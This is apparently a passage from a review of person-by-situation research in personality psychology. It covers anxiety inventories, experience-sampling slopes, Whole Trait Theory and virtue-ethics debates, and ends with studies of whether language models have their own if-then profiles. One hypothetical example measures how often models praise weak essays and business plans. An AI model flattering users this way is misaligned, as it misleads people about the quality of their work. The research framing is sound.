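In the 1960s, Endler and Hunt measured person-by-situation interactions with the S-R (stimulus-response) Inventory of Anxiousness. People imagined situations such as setting off on a long car trip, speaking to a large group or receiving a police summons, and rated several reactions to each. Lakey reports that across 22 samples, the interaction accounted for 17 percent of the variance in anxiety, differences in people's general levels of anxiety for 8 percent, and differences between situations for 7 percent.

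The interaction was about twice as large as either of the others, but one session is not enough to distinguish a lasting pattern from momentary noise. These figures give a correlation between situations of about 8 / (8 + 17), or .32. Averaging over repeated sessions would leave the correlation at .32 if the 17 percent is a lasting pattern, and raise it toward 1 if it is noise.

The shares of variance are also poor measures of how much traits matter. *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975), a critique of Endler and Hunt's method, starts from two results that seem to conflict. The questionnaire had a reliability of .95, yet only 5 percent of its variance was due to persons. Both can be true because the score averages 150 questions, and with that many, an average correlation of only .11 between answers is enough for a reliability of .95.

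According to the critique, differences between situations should not count in the total used to judge differences between persons. Adding a few very frightening situations to the list lowers the persons' share, although nobody's personality has changed. *The appropriateness of using the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness* raises the related problem that Endler and Hunt did not choose the situations at random. Their percentages therefore describe this questionnaire and do not show how much persons and situations matter in life.

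### Other people as situations

Some researchers treat other people as the situations. Everyone in a group rates or works with everyone else, and the researchers calculate the interaction as before. For example, a woman may be calm with most people but tense around one man whom everyone else finds soothing. Lakey's review includes results from this design and from studies of ordinary situations.

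| What researchers measured | Interaction | People's general levels | Situations or partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in imagined situations | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| Big Five traits across situations, Dutch and Italian students | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Big Five traits across situations, Dutch students and their peers | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Anxiety that members of therapy groups aroused in each other | 37% | 15% | 3% |
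| How supportive people found particular individuals | 62% | 27% | 7% |
| Performance in a video game, rated by the player | 74% | 23% | none found |
| Performance in the same game, measured objectively | 35% | 63% | none found |

The last two rows come from groups of four strangers who played a warfare game, each person pairing up with each of the other three. The interaction was about twice as large in the players' own ratings as in the objective measure. Perhaps players thought they had done well when they enjoyed a teammate's company. In both rows the shares add up to almost 100 percent, with almost none of the variation attributed to luck, so some of the apparent interaction is probably luck in a particular game.

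The shares attributed to these interactions range from 12 to 74 percent, so no single figure describes their size. Lakey complains that researchers repeatedly find a large interaction but make no further progress in explaining it.

### Baseball coaches when winning and losing

Smith, Shoda and colleagues returned to direct observation in *Behavioral signatures at the ballpark* (2009). They recorded how youth baseball coaches behaved during half-innings when their team was winning, losing or in a close game. These situations recurred, so the researchers could check whether a coach's pattern of behavior across them was stable. Most coaches had stable, distinctive patterns in how much they supported and instructed their players.

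This extends the evidence from troubled children to adults in an ordinary activity. However, Shoda had also helped run the camp study, and each profile covered only three situations, so about one coach in three would have a profile stability above .50 by chance alone.

The study also found that a coach's overall rates of supportive, punitive and instructional behavior explained little of how much the players liked that coach. Behavior in particular situations was more closely related to liking. Observers recorded the behavior and players reported the liking, so the result can't come from one person's way of answering questions. But splitting each behavior by situation gives researchers more measures to test, and some will fit better by chance. Repeating the study with a second group of coaches would show whether the same situations mattered again.

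### A slope for each person

In experience sampling, people answer a short questionnaire several times a day about what they are doing and how they are thinking, feeling and behaving. In a series of studies published in 2001, the personality psychologist William Fleeson had students do this five times a day for two to three weeks. According to *Personality dynamics at work* (Beckmann, Birney and colleagues, 2021), most students varied considerably from one report to the next, while their averages stayed relatively stable.

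Daily life doesn't give everyone the same five situations, so researchers cannot easily build a profile like those from the camp. They usually choose a feature that every situation has to some degree, such as how demanding a task is, and fit a line to each person's reports:

behavior = individual's average + slope × (demand − individual's average demand) + noise

A person's if-then rule for demand is the slope showing how much their conscientiousness changes as tasks become more demanding than usual for them. Suppose all the ratings run from 0 to 100. Nina has a slope of .30, so when a task is 20 points more demanding than usual for her, she works 6 points more conscientiously than usual. Omar has a slope of −.10, so he works 2 points less conscientiously than usual when demand rises by the same amount. Nina and Omar could still have the same average conscientiousness.

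A person's line will tilt somewhat by chance, especially if it is based on few reports. Researchers therefore fit all the lines together in a multilevel model, which uses the scatter of reports around the lines to estimate how much the slopes would differ by chance alone. The model's estimate of slope variance is the variation beyond that amount. This separates differences in reaction from noise during the study, but researchers need a second period of reports to tell whether the differences last.

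A straight line also simplifies how people react. A student who works best under moderate pressure and gives up under heavy pressure could have a slope of zero, despite reacting strongly to both.

### Australian managers and demanding tasks

Beckmann and colleagues studied 346 managers from large Australian organizations, including an airline business and an insurer, who were taking a two-year professional development program. During up to five three-day training sessions, the managers reported on tasks that were the same for everyone. At work, 200 of them also answered questions up to five times a day for 15 working days. The training sessions produced 6,627 reports, and the workplace surveys produced 7,737.

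The managers rated how hard, efficiently and systematically they were working and how focused they were. Together, these ratings measured conscientiousness at that moment. Questions about feeling tense, frustrated, sad or stressed measured momentary neuroticism, and two questions about difficulty and time pressure measured demand.

| Reaction and setting | Average slope | Range covering about 95% of managers | Share of all variance due to differences in slopes |
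|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness in training | .06 | −.24 to .35 | 4% |
| Conscientiousness at work | .30 | −.08 to .68 | 5% |
| Neuroticism in training | .27 | .07 to .47 | 2% |
| Neuroticism at work | .31 | .03 to .58 | 3% |

The ranges and shares are calculated from the variances that Beckmann and colleagues published. Almost every manager became more tense or upset as tasks became more demanding, and the managers differed only in how much. A single trait that shows more strongly under pressure could produce this pattern, and managers who scored higher on a neuroticism questionnaire tended to show steeper increases (correlations of .21 in training and .25 at work).

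Conscientiousness in training, by contrast, hardly changed with task demand for the average manager, but about a third of managers became less conscientious as tasks got harder, while others became more conscientious. This is closer to the crossing pattern that Mischel and Shoda had in mind. How a manager reacted was almost unrelated to their score on a conscientiousness questionnaire (a correlation of −.06).

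Shares of 2 to 5 percent are much smaller than Endler and Hunt's 17 percent, partly because the slopes exclude noise and partly because they cover only one feature of situations. A manager may react just as distinctively to criticism, an audience or a particular colleague, but a slope for demand would not capture those reactions.

The managers themselves judged how demanding each task was. In training, where everyone had the same tasks, managers who found them more demanding on average also reported much more neuroticism (a correlation of .64). Feeling tense may make a task seem harder, so part of a steep slope may reflect the effect of mood on judgments of demand rather than the effect of demands on mood. CAPS can accommodate this because it treats a person's interpretation of a situation as part of personality. But to predict what a manager will do when a deadline moves forward, a researcher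 needs to measure the deadline separately from the manager's judgment of it.

### Standard situations and everyday ones

Kuper and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by using standardized pictures and videos. Their two online studies had 622 and 818 participants. One used 62 pictures, and the other used 62 videos filmed from a first-person perspective. The researchers found a large overall interaction between person and situation. They also found sizable differences in people's slopes, which measure how much a person's reactions change with a feature of the situation. Each slope is estimated across many pictures or videos, so noise in a single answer affects it less than it affects the measured reaction to one picture. The design cannot show whether a person would have the same slope a month later.

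*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* compares a controlled setting with everyday life. In the laboratory, people took part in structured video calls with someone of their own sex. The researchers examined 40 links between how people saw the situation and their Big Five behavior and feelings at the time. A model with a separate slope for each person fitted best for 28 of these links. The other 12 involved seeing the situation as hostile, romantic or deceptive, which the calls gave people little reason to do. In daily life, separate slopes fitted best for all 45 links.

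The everyday slopes differed partly for reasons that an observer could in principle check, including who was present, where people were and what they were doing. For example, two students might both talk more in situations they find pleasant, but one is usually at parties in those situations and the other is in the library with one friend. Their slopes could differ because of where they spend their time, even if they would react alike in the same room. Showing everyone the same pictures rules out this explanation, while everyday reports measure how much people's reactions differ in the places they actually go.

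### How long slopes last

The managers' slopes correlated only weakly from one training session to another over the two years, with averages of .17 for conscientiousness and .29 for neuroticism. These correlations measure how well people kept their rank on a single slope, so they aren't comparable with the camp's profile stabilities.

Low correlations could mean that the slopes changed or that the researchers measured them poorly. No manager gave more than 32 reports across the five sessions, so each session's slope was estimated from only about six. With six reports, the published variances imply a reliability of roughly .30 for conscientiousness slopes and .25 for neuroticism slopes. Even slopes that never changed would correlate only about that much between sessions. The neuroticism result is therefore what lasting slopes would produce, while the conscientiousness result could more easily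 reflect real change. Both conclusions are tentative because some correlations were based on as few as 50 managers.

The comparison of training with work is more encouraging. Managers whose conscientiousness rose with demand in training tended to react the same way in their jobs (r = .34), and the correlation for neuroticism slopes was .26. The managers' reactions therefore carried over to some extent from one setting to another, which the camp study could not show for children's signatures. However, these correlations come from only 137 people.

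A larger set of five studies, with 952 people and 32,052 reports from everyday life, covered many more features of situations and all of the Big Five. The average reliability of the slopes was .47. After correction for unreliability, slopes from two periods a short time apart correlated .43 on average, where 1 would mean perfect stability. Without the correction, the correlation would be about .47 × .43, or .20, which is close to the managers' results. People therefore have real differences in slope, and some of these differences last, but many people's slopes change noticeably even over short periods.

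Reacting strongly to situations does not seem to be a general trait either. Managers whose conscientiousness reacted strongly to demand did not tend to react strongly in neuroticism as well (the two slopes correlated at −.23 in training and .01 at work). However, managers whose conscientiousness fluctuated a lot overall also tended to fluctuate in neuroticism (.35 and .54). Someone who is generally changeable may therefore have no unusual reaction to any particular feature of a situation.

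### What slopes add to averages

In the five studies of everyday life, slopes were only weakly and inconsistently related to people's average behavior, trait scores and happiness. Unreliable measurement weakens such correlations, but with a reliability of .47 a strong relationship should still have been visible. Slopes therefore seem to reflect more than how much of a trait people have. They formed four groups, one of which consisted of reactions involving neurotic feelings. This means people's reactions are not completely idiosyncratic, and psychologists may be able to compare them on a few dimensions, much as they compare average levels.

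Researchers have found it difficult to predict from people's traits how strongly they will react to a situation. Kuper and colleagues tested interactions between particular traits and particular features of situations and found that they were very small, though some were statistically significant. Research across countries, published in 2026, also found small interactions, with little evidence that they differed by country. Psychologists can therefore be confident that people react differently to the same criticism, but they cannot tell from a Big Five questionnaire who will react most.

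In some settings, people's reactions may depend partly on their ability. The managers who did better on a test of abstract reasoning became more conscientious as training tasks grew harder (a correlation of .25 with the slope), and their neuroticism increased less (−.20). The test measured performance, so this result cannot come from a habit of giving similar answers to different questions. At work, however, the corresponding correlations were only .10 and .01. People are freer to choose their tasks there, which may hide a difference that appears when everyone has to do the same ones.

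Slopes may predict outcomes that averages don't. Beckmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which employees who became more conscientious as demands increased performed better, whereas those whose conscientiousness simply fluctuated performed worse. In another study of employees, three of six slopes predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance. A supervisor might well value someone who saves effort on routine paperwork and concentrates when a client has an emergency, a pattern that an average would not show.

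Slopes were less useful for predicting changes in personality. After the researchers controlled for average levels and other differences, neither of the managers' slopes significantly predicted changes in their conscientiousness or neuroticism scores over the two years. Another study, however, found that adolescents whose moods worsened more after conflict later became more neurotic. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because conflict at home and a demanding task at work are different triggers.

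Niclas Kuper, who has had a project on such slopes with the German Research Foundation (DFG) since 2024, writes in DFG's *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables* that previous studies almost always used a single method, often self-report. This is a weakness in most of this evidence, because if the same person rates both the situation and the behavior, a slope may partly measure how that person uses the rating scale. The coaches and the camp children are exceptions because other people recorded what they did.

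## Average levels or if-then profiles as the definition of personality

Psychologists have good evidence that people differ in their average behavior and, less predictably, in how they react to particular situations. They still disagree about which of these differences should define personality. The answer affects what a personality test should measure and whether it makes sense to call someone honest without saying where and with whom.

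### How widely one person's behavior ranges

William Fleeson's experience-sampling studies provide evidence for both sides. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), he used students' repeated reports to measure how often each student acted at each level of the Big Five traits. As he explains in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), people in such studies rate their current behavior from 1 to 7, for example from not at all extraverted to very extraverted. After two or three weeks, each person's ratings on a trait form a distribution.

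The typical student regularly acted at nearly every level of every trait. A student's behavior varied from one occasion to the next about as much as the student's emotions did, and more than students' averages differed from one another. But the averages were stable. Fleeson found that students' averages for one week typically correlated at about .9 with their averages for another.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose students' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.7, and each student's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 around that student's own average. A student who averages 4 will then give ratings between 2 and 6 about 95 percent of the time. If students' deviations from their own averages are unrelated from one moment to the next, their ratings at two moments will correlate only .49 / (.49 + 1), or .33. With five reports a day, each weekly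 average covers 35 ratings, and the averages for two weeks will correlate .94.

Some of the spread must come from careless or changeable use of the rating scale. But Fleeson also found a pattern that random error would not produce. Students differed reliably in how much they varied, and those whose extraversion varied most tended to react most to cues such as the time of day and the number of people around them.

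### Whole Trait Theory

A distribution shows how often someone acts in a certain way, but not in which situations. Suppose Priya is very outgoing with friends (a 6) and quiet in seminars (a 2), while Tom is quiet with friends (a 2) and very outgoing in seminars (a 6). If both spend half their time in each setting, their distributions are identical even though their if-then profiles are opposite.

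Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) dealt with this in *Whole trait theory* by dividing a trait into two parts. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's momentary behavior, thoughts and feelings. The explanatory part is the mental processes that produce them, including how the person interprets a situation and what they want from it. Priya and Tom match on the descriptive part but differ on the explanatory part.

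Goals may account for much of the variation. *Against Reductivist Character Realism*, a philosophical critique of several theories of character, cites a 2012 study in which people's current goals predicted 50 to 75 percent of the variance in their momentary states. But if people report both their goals and their behavior, the two answers may partly overlap. For example, someone who says she is trying to be the life of the party has almost said that she is acting extraverted.

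Much of the explanatory part of Whole Trait Theory comes from the tradition that produced CAPS. The two theories differ mainly on where research should begin. Fleeson and Jayawickreme take the Big Five as given and look for the processes behind each trait. Mischel and Shoda would map one area of life at a time and would not expect the results to match the Big Five.

### The case for averages

Trait psychologists point first to what average trait levels predict. Fleeson's list includes happiness, career success, marital satisfaction and lifespan. *Personality, capability, and context*, a review of 30 years of research on the Big Five traits, includes a synthesis of more than 50 meta-analyses that found consistent links between these traits and performance.

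Averages also let people who know someone from different settings describe the same thing. A sister and a manager may never have seen a man in the same situation, but both can say whether he is more talkative than most people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis Goldberg looked for the most useful dimensions in ordinary language because he assumed that the differences that matter most in daily life will get names. He had people rate themselves or others on long lists of adjectives, then used factor analysis to find words that went together, such as "fearful" and "fretful." He found five dimensions, and other researchers arrived at much the same five with questionnaires made of whole sentences.

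The third advantage of average levels is that they require less data. The Big Five describe a person with five scores. Scoring each trait separately in the five situations at the summer camp would take 25, each based on repeated observations. A questionnaire takes minutes, and its scores agree closely with the averages of people's momentary reports, according to *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a diary study that applies Whole Trait Theory to character. The same study notes that psychologists still debate what those averages capture.

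All of this can be true even if an average causes nothing. A family's average monthly spending predicts whether it will run out of money, although no one in the family decides the average.

### What Mischel and Shoda say an average leaves out

Mischel and Shoda treat a person's average behavior as one output of a personality system. Their simulated people differed consistently in friendliness, although none had a friendliness trait. On this view, a psychologist who defines personality as a set of averages describes one output of the system without explaining the system itself.

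They also object that averaging discards what is most distinctive about a person, the reactions that recur in particular situations. In *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality*, they suggest grouping people into types by the processes and profiles they share, so that studying profiles doesn't require a separate theory for each person.

Trait psychologists can accept most of this and still ask how much information an average loses. That depends on how large and lasting the individual patterns are. Later studies of slopes found real patterns, but they often changed within a short time. If a psychologist replaced a stable average with a profile that had shifted by the next month, the description would be more detailed but less accurate.

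### Where the predictions differ

An earlier example helps to separate the real disagreements from the verbal ones. In that example, .20 of the variance in children's scores came from differences in their averages, .30 from stable reactions to particular situations and .50 from noise. The table shows how well two kinds of record would predict later behavior if researchers had unlimited observations of each kind.

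| What the researcher knows about each child | One act in a familiar situation | One act in a new situation | Average over many new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many situations | .45 | .45 | 1.00 |
| Average over many occasions of the familiar situation | .71 | .28 | .63 |

A child's responses to earlier warnings are a better guide to how the child will take a teacher's next one than the child's average behavior is. For a school choosing someone for a long trip full of unfamiliar situations, the overall average is more useful. Success in careers and marriage depends on thousands of acts, so averages ought to predict it well even if people do have if-then profiles.

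The average-level and if-then views lead to different predictions about how a child will behave in a new situation. If a child's reactions to different situations are unrelated, the child's average is the best guide to a new one. CAPS implies that researchers can predict better if they know what the new situation will mean to the child. For example, a girl who lashes out when an adult's warning makes her feel humiliated should also lash out the first time a swimming coach corrects her in public, if that makes her feel the same way. If researchers mapped such meanings in advance and their predictions were no better than the child's average, CAPS would have added little.

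Other disagreements are about words, and no observation of Priya could settle them. Fleeson would call her average, her spread and the processes behind them a whole trait. Mischel and Shoda would call the processes her personality and treat her average and spread as its results.

### Whether the debate ended

In 2004, Fleeson wrote that the debate was ending because both sides were right. Traits predict a single act poorly but long-run averages very well. He concluded that psychologists should study traits "without apology" and also study the processes that make behavior change from moment to moment.

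That is a fair account of the original debate. Few psychologists still claim that personality doesn't exist or expect a trait score to predict what someone will do on a particular occasion.

But this settlement doesn't cover the question that Mischel and Shoda raised, because a reaction that a person repeats whenever a certain situation comes up is neither a passing moment nor an overall average. Fleeson acknowledged that psychologists still had to discover how far such reactions explain behavior. Baumert, Schmitt and colleagues later argued in *Integrating Personality Structure, Personality Process, and Personality Development* that researchers must study these three subjects together. Fleeson and Jayawickreme were among the 19 authors, and their argument suggests that the two approaches had not yet merged.

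So the debate over whether traits exist has ended, while the one over how best to describe an individual continues with less hostility.

### Why averages are a poor measure of honesty

Moral character is the hardest case for defining personality by average levels. If a club treasurer handles 99 of 100 payments honestly but keeps a large one because nobody will check it, her average honesty is 99 percent, yet no member would call her an honest treasurer. A few unusual days make little difference to how talkative someone seems, but in judging honesty, people care about the worst days and whether they come when the stakes are high and nobody is looking.

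Philosophers who follow Aristotle set a similar standard. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, points out that Aristotle expected good people never to behave viciously and thought virtue was most evident in difficult circumstances. Whole Trait Theory's distribution of the treasurer's behavior would at least include her theft, and her if-then profile would show what triggered it. Fleeson and Jayawickreme ask in *Whole trait theory: Does it work for virtue?* whether their theory applies to virtue, because most of the evidence for it concerns ordinary personality traits.

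### Doris and local traits

Doris argues that most people lack broad virtues. One of his main examples is an experiment that Alice Isen and Paula Levin published in 1972. They left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers but not others. As each caller left, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

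Nobody went through the experiment twice, so it did not directly show that any one person was inconsistent. But if only chance determined who found a dime, the gap in helping between the two groups implies that at least five in six callers would have helped with the dime and not without it. Doris reasons that if a dime makes the difference, compassion does not explain the help, because a compassionate person responds to someone's need, which was the same in both cases.

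Doris thinks a sufficiently detailed list of a person's local traits could describe that person well, and he does not conclude that people behave randomly. Two such traits could be helping after finding a dime and not helping after finding nothing. He also advises a married person who is invited to dinner by a flirtatious colleague to decline, instead of relying on good character to resist temptation after drinking wine.

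The evidence has since weakened. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions replication problems with the dime study, though other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. The philosopher Mark Alfano writes in *A plague on both your houses* that the most troubling effects, in which morally trivial details change behavior, tend to replicate poorly or not at all. He gives more weight to situational features that provide reasons to act, such as a duty to perform or a chance to deceive someone. In the research he cites, eight such features explained 24 to 74 percent of the variance in behavior, and broad traits explained 3 to 18 percent. The exact shares depend on which situations researchers sample. Some of this situational influence is also compatible with virtue, since a virtuous person should respond to a duty.

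This criticism does not show that people are consistent. Hartshorne and May found low correlations across opportunities to cheat and steal, which are morally serious acts, and their findings do not depend on the dime study.

Many defenders of virtue reply that they never expected it to be common. Plato and Aristotle both thought it rare, so experiments in which most people behave badly don't contradict them. Doris answers that virtue is much less useful if it is rare. Its defenders have usually claimed that a good upbringing can produce it and that it explains what people do, but if almost nobody has it, upbringing seldom produces it and it explains little of what people do.

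A more serious problem is that Doris does not say clearly what counts as one situation. *Lack of Character*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates this objection with Henry, who is honest at work but not at home or with friends. Work includes filling in expense claims, writing references and talking to clients. If one local trait covers all of these, it is already fairly broad, and Doris needs to explain why it does not extend beyond work. If each needs its own trait, the list of traits becomes little more than a record of what Henry has done.

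### Snow and Russell: situations with the same meaning

Nancy Snow and Daniel Russell, philosophers who defend virtue, use CAPS to answer the question that Doris leaves open. According to Alfano's *Virtues, Intelligences, and Situations*, both say in their books that two situations are alike if the person sees them as alike. An experimenter who calls Henry inconsistent has compared settings that look similar from outside. Henry may follow one rule at work and at home, telling the truth wherever people trust him and lying wherever he feels accused. His wife's questions about money feel like accusations to him, but his clients' questions don't.

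Snow and Russell then identify virtues with the stable patterns described by CAPS in which a person responds intelligently to good reasons. Snow explains how a narrow pattern might become a broad one. For example, a woman notices that she is generous in a good mood and stingy in a bad one. She sees that other people's need gives her the same reason to help in either mood, and practices looking at requests as she would in a good mood. If she succeeds, her generosity no longer depends on her mood.

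Russell emphasizes practical wisdom, the ability to work out what a virtue requires in a particular case. His example is a man deciding whether doctors should take extreme measures to save his mother, who may survive only to suffer for a long time. Wanting to be compassionate doesn't tell him what to do. Two compassionate people might therefore make opposite choices for their mothers, and an observer who recorded only the choices would see inconsistency.

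But a consistent rule need not be a virtue. Henry follows a stable rule that leads him to lie to his wife. A thief who sees every theft as taking back what the world owes him is also consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, CAPS would fit people with virtues, vices or something in between, so Doris could accept much of the model and still deny that most people are virtuous.

Snow and Russell therefore need people to see situations correctly as well as consistently. Doris replies that in the experiment that linked being in a hurry with not helping, some of the hurried people apparently failed to notice that anyone needed help. If haste can change what people notice, how they see a situation may be no more stable than how they act in it.

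Alfano adds two complaints in *A plague on both your houses*. The first is that researchers developed CAPS with troubled young people, who are an unlikely basis for a theory of virtue. This overlooks the Carleton students and the dating couples, although researchers didn't choose either group for its virtue. The second, which is harder to answer, is that Russell openly calls his own theory of virtue unfalsifiable. If a defender may always redescribe a situation until the behavior looks consistent, no record of Henry's conduct could count against his honesty. To test whether Henry is honest, someone would have to specify in advance what situations mean to him, as with the units of CAPS.

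### Miller's mixed traits

The philosopher Christian Miller agrees with Doris that most people lack the virtues but disagrees that they have only local traits. He thinks people have broad traits that are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. According to *Against Reductivist Character Realism*, he describes one such trait as a cluster of beliefs and desires about helping, and says that moods, empathy and embarrassment can strengthen it or hold it back.

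Such a cluster could explain why the same person helps in one emergency and not in another. In an experiment published in 1969, people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 percent tried to help, but only 7 percent did when sitting with a stranger who did nothing. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argue that fear of embarrassment explains much of the behavior in such studies. A man might sincerely want to help the woman and also dread looking foolish if she turns out to be fine. He would have both concerns whether or not he was alone, but the stranger's calm would make him more afraid of looking foolish.

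On this account, Henry wants both to tell the truth and to avoid blame, and which desire he acts on depends on who is asking. He is therefore neither an honest man with lapses nor a dishonest one. Miller and the CAPS theorists would explain him in much the same way, but Miller adds a moral standard, which Henry's trait does not meet.

Miller is less impressed by CAPS itself. In *Does the CAPS Model Improve Our Understanding of Personality and Character?* (2016), he argues that the model puts basic common sense about the mind into technical language, since people already knew that beliefs and desires affect how someone reacts. This criticism seems right about the list of units but less fair to the measurements, because no one would have known from common sense how stable the campers' profiles were.

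*Against Reductivist Character Realism* objects to Miller's claim that a trait is nothing more than a cluster of smaller dispositions. It argues that such accounts risk being circular or conflicting with ordinary judgments about character. For example, defining generosity as the beliefs and desires that make a person generous is circular, but a fixed list of beliefs and desires could exclude someone who gives freely for a reason that isn't on it. The paper instead treats the trait as more basic than the particular beliefs and desires that go with it.

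The greater problem for Miller is that a mixed trait can fit any conduct. He can explain Henry's honesty by his wish to be honest and his lies by his fear of blame. Suppose Henry becomes the treasurer of a club. Doris would have little basis for a prediction unless the job closely resembles something Henry has done before. Miller could predict that Henry will report an error he finds in the accounts if the members trust him, and hide it if they have already begun to suspect him. A broad trait has an advantage over a list of local ones only if such predictions come true.

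## Whether language models have if-then profiles of their own

Researchers can repeat the same conversation with a language model a hundred times, which they couldn't do with Henry to test whether he lies whenever he feels accused. The model starts each conversation without remembering the last one, unless its developers have added a memory. Researchers can also put dozens of models through identical situations, whereas each child at the summer camp met a different mix of teasing and praise. But before they can measure a model's if-then profile, they have to decide what counts as an individual, a situation and an occasion.

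### Individuals, situations and occasions

The individual whose if-then profile is measured could be a model, a fine-tuned version of it, or a persona it is prompted to adopt. Comparing ten models shows whether ten ways of training have produced different patterns, while having one model answer as 50 police officers shows how the officers' descriptions affect its answers. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) notes that a human personality belongs to one self that acts continuously, while a model is a set of weights (numbers learned in training) that people use in many roles.

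The same model can have different if-then profiles depending on the program it runs in. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, which are programs that let a model work through a task in several steps. Both agent systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models. When the prompt placed GPT-4o-mini in a setting such as a home or a restaurant, its conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points on a scale that goes up to 60. In AutoGen, one of the agent systems, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several places. A profile of GPT-4o-mini may therefore be a poor guide to how a product built on it will react.

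For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the task it sets. Researchers have to decide how to group prompts, as they did with the children's encounters at the camp. They might group them by topic even though the model's answers depend on whether the user sounds upset.

Researchers can sample a model's answers to the same prompt repeatedly, as they would observe a person in the same situation on several occasions. The answers can differ because a model chooses each word partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling the amount of randomness. In practice, the answers often agree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 2,357 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to ask a sister who has just lost her job to repay $500, and collected 20 answers to each dilemma from every model. Even where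 people were evenly divided, models mostly gave the same recommendation more than 90 percent of the time.

A profile built from ten of those answers would almost perfectly match one built from the other ten, but this would be weak evidence of a signature. At the camp, a child's profile had to repeat even though the child heard a different insult in a different place each time. The closest equivalent for a model is a new prompt of the same kind, with a different relative, debt and wording.

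### Wording, shared effects and a model's own pattern

Suppose a researcher measures how often three models praise weak work. Model A praises 30 percent of weak school essays and 50 percent of weak business plans. Model B praises 20 and 40 percent. Both praise the plans 20 points more often, so this difference is an effect of the type of work and doesn't distinguish either model. Model C reverses the pattern, praising 45 percent of the essays and 25 percent of the plans. This reversal is a signature only if it recurs with new essays, new plans and reworded instructions. If rewording alone can move a rate by 20 points, the reversal may be noise.

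Rewording questions can change a model's answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than 2 million questionnaire responses from 25 open models, using 250 orders of the questions and 100 rewordings of each question. Changing the order alone could shift the scores considerably. Larger models varied less, but even those with over 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale for single questions. Scores for a whole questionnaire would vary less. Having a model reason before it answered usually made the answers more variable.

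Context effects that models share are harder to notice, because someone who tests only one model can mistake them for its personality. Yu and colleagues published a coefficient for how much each of six places changed each model's scores. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, a bar had the smallest effect and a vehicle the largest. The six coefficients correlate above .99 between any two of these models, though each model comes from a different company. In the human study that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, the bar had the largest effect and the vehicle the smallest. The models therefore seem to share a pattern that people don't have.

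The models differed in which trait scores changed. Gemini's scores for openness and extraversion rose in several places, while GPT-4o-mini's score for conscientiousness fell slightly. Such differences could be part of a signature if they recurred under new descriptions of the same places. But a questionnaire records only a model's self-description, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found considerable gaps between models' self-descriptions and their advice. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive choice in a concrete dilemma.

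### Ten models and 100,000 words

The clearest attempt to separate a model's own pattern from everything else uses single words as the situations. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate 107,083 words in 14 ways, including how positive, how exciting, how concrete and how masculine or feminine each word was. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, which produced 74.9 million usable ratings. They then divided the ratings on each scale as follows:

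rating = overall average + word's usual rating + model's offset + model-by-word part + noise

Kriegmair and Wulff call the second term "trait," but it is a consensus among the models and corresponds to a situation's usual effect. The model's offset is how high or low it rates words in general, which corresponds to elevation. The model-by-word part corresponds to the shape of an if-then profile. A model has such a shape if it rates "thunder" as more exciting than other models do and "wedding" as less exciting, even after the researchers adjust for its offset.

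On average, consensus accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance and the model-by-word part for 16.9 percent. The rest was offset and noise. The model-by-word part was smallest for ratings of how positive a word was (4.8 percent) and largest for ratings of whether it seemed masculine or feminine (34.0 percent). To check that their method did not create the effect, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings without any model-by-word part, and the estimate for that part was less than 0.033 percent of the variance. Endler and Hunt's interaction for human anxiety also accounted for about 17 percent of the variance, but that figure included noise from the single session.

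Each scale had a single fixed prompt, so the five repetitions separate the model-by-word part from random sampling but not from the effects of the prompt's wording. Kriegmair and Wulff also predicted each model's unusual ratings on one scale from its unusual ratings on the other 13, which used different prompts. These predictions were 1.7 to 3.4 times as good as predictions from other models' unusual ratings. Something about how a model treats particular words therefore carries over between scales, which makes prompt wording a less likely explanation.

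That could reflect a gap in vocabulary, because a model that misunderstands a rare word may rate it strangely on several scales. A model's rating of the word "insult" is also weak evidence of how it responds to an insult, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the ratings predict behavior.

The morality ratings had an unusually large offset, meaning that some models gave higher ratings than others to words in general. Each model rated how strongly it related a word to morality, rules or anything else that governed its behavior, so a model with a high offset connects more of the dictionary with morality. That doesn't show that it behaves any better, so the offset isn't evidence for a good-versus-bad factor.

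### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, used situations closer to the way people use models. They asked five models to choose between two countries, for example the one with the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. The prompts contained no instructions to take on a different character.

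For each model and each of six questions about countries, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, which gave 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of them. On Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers also tested smaller changes. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons for that model, compared with 10 percent for rewording, which earlier researchers had mostly tested, and 5 percent for changing the temperature.

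All five models shared some of these shifts. Compared with its average across contexts, each model ranked Global South countries higher in a video script and Global North countries higher when it had no task. Earlier researchers had tested a model without a task and reported a general preference for the Global North. Because having no task is also a situation, it may have produced part of the preference they measured.

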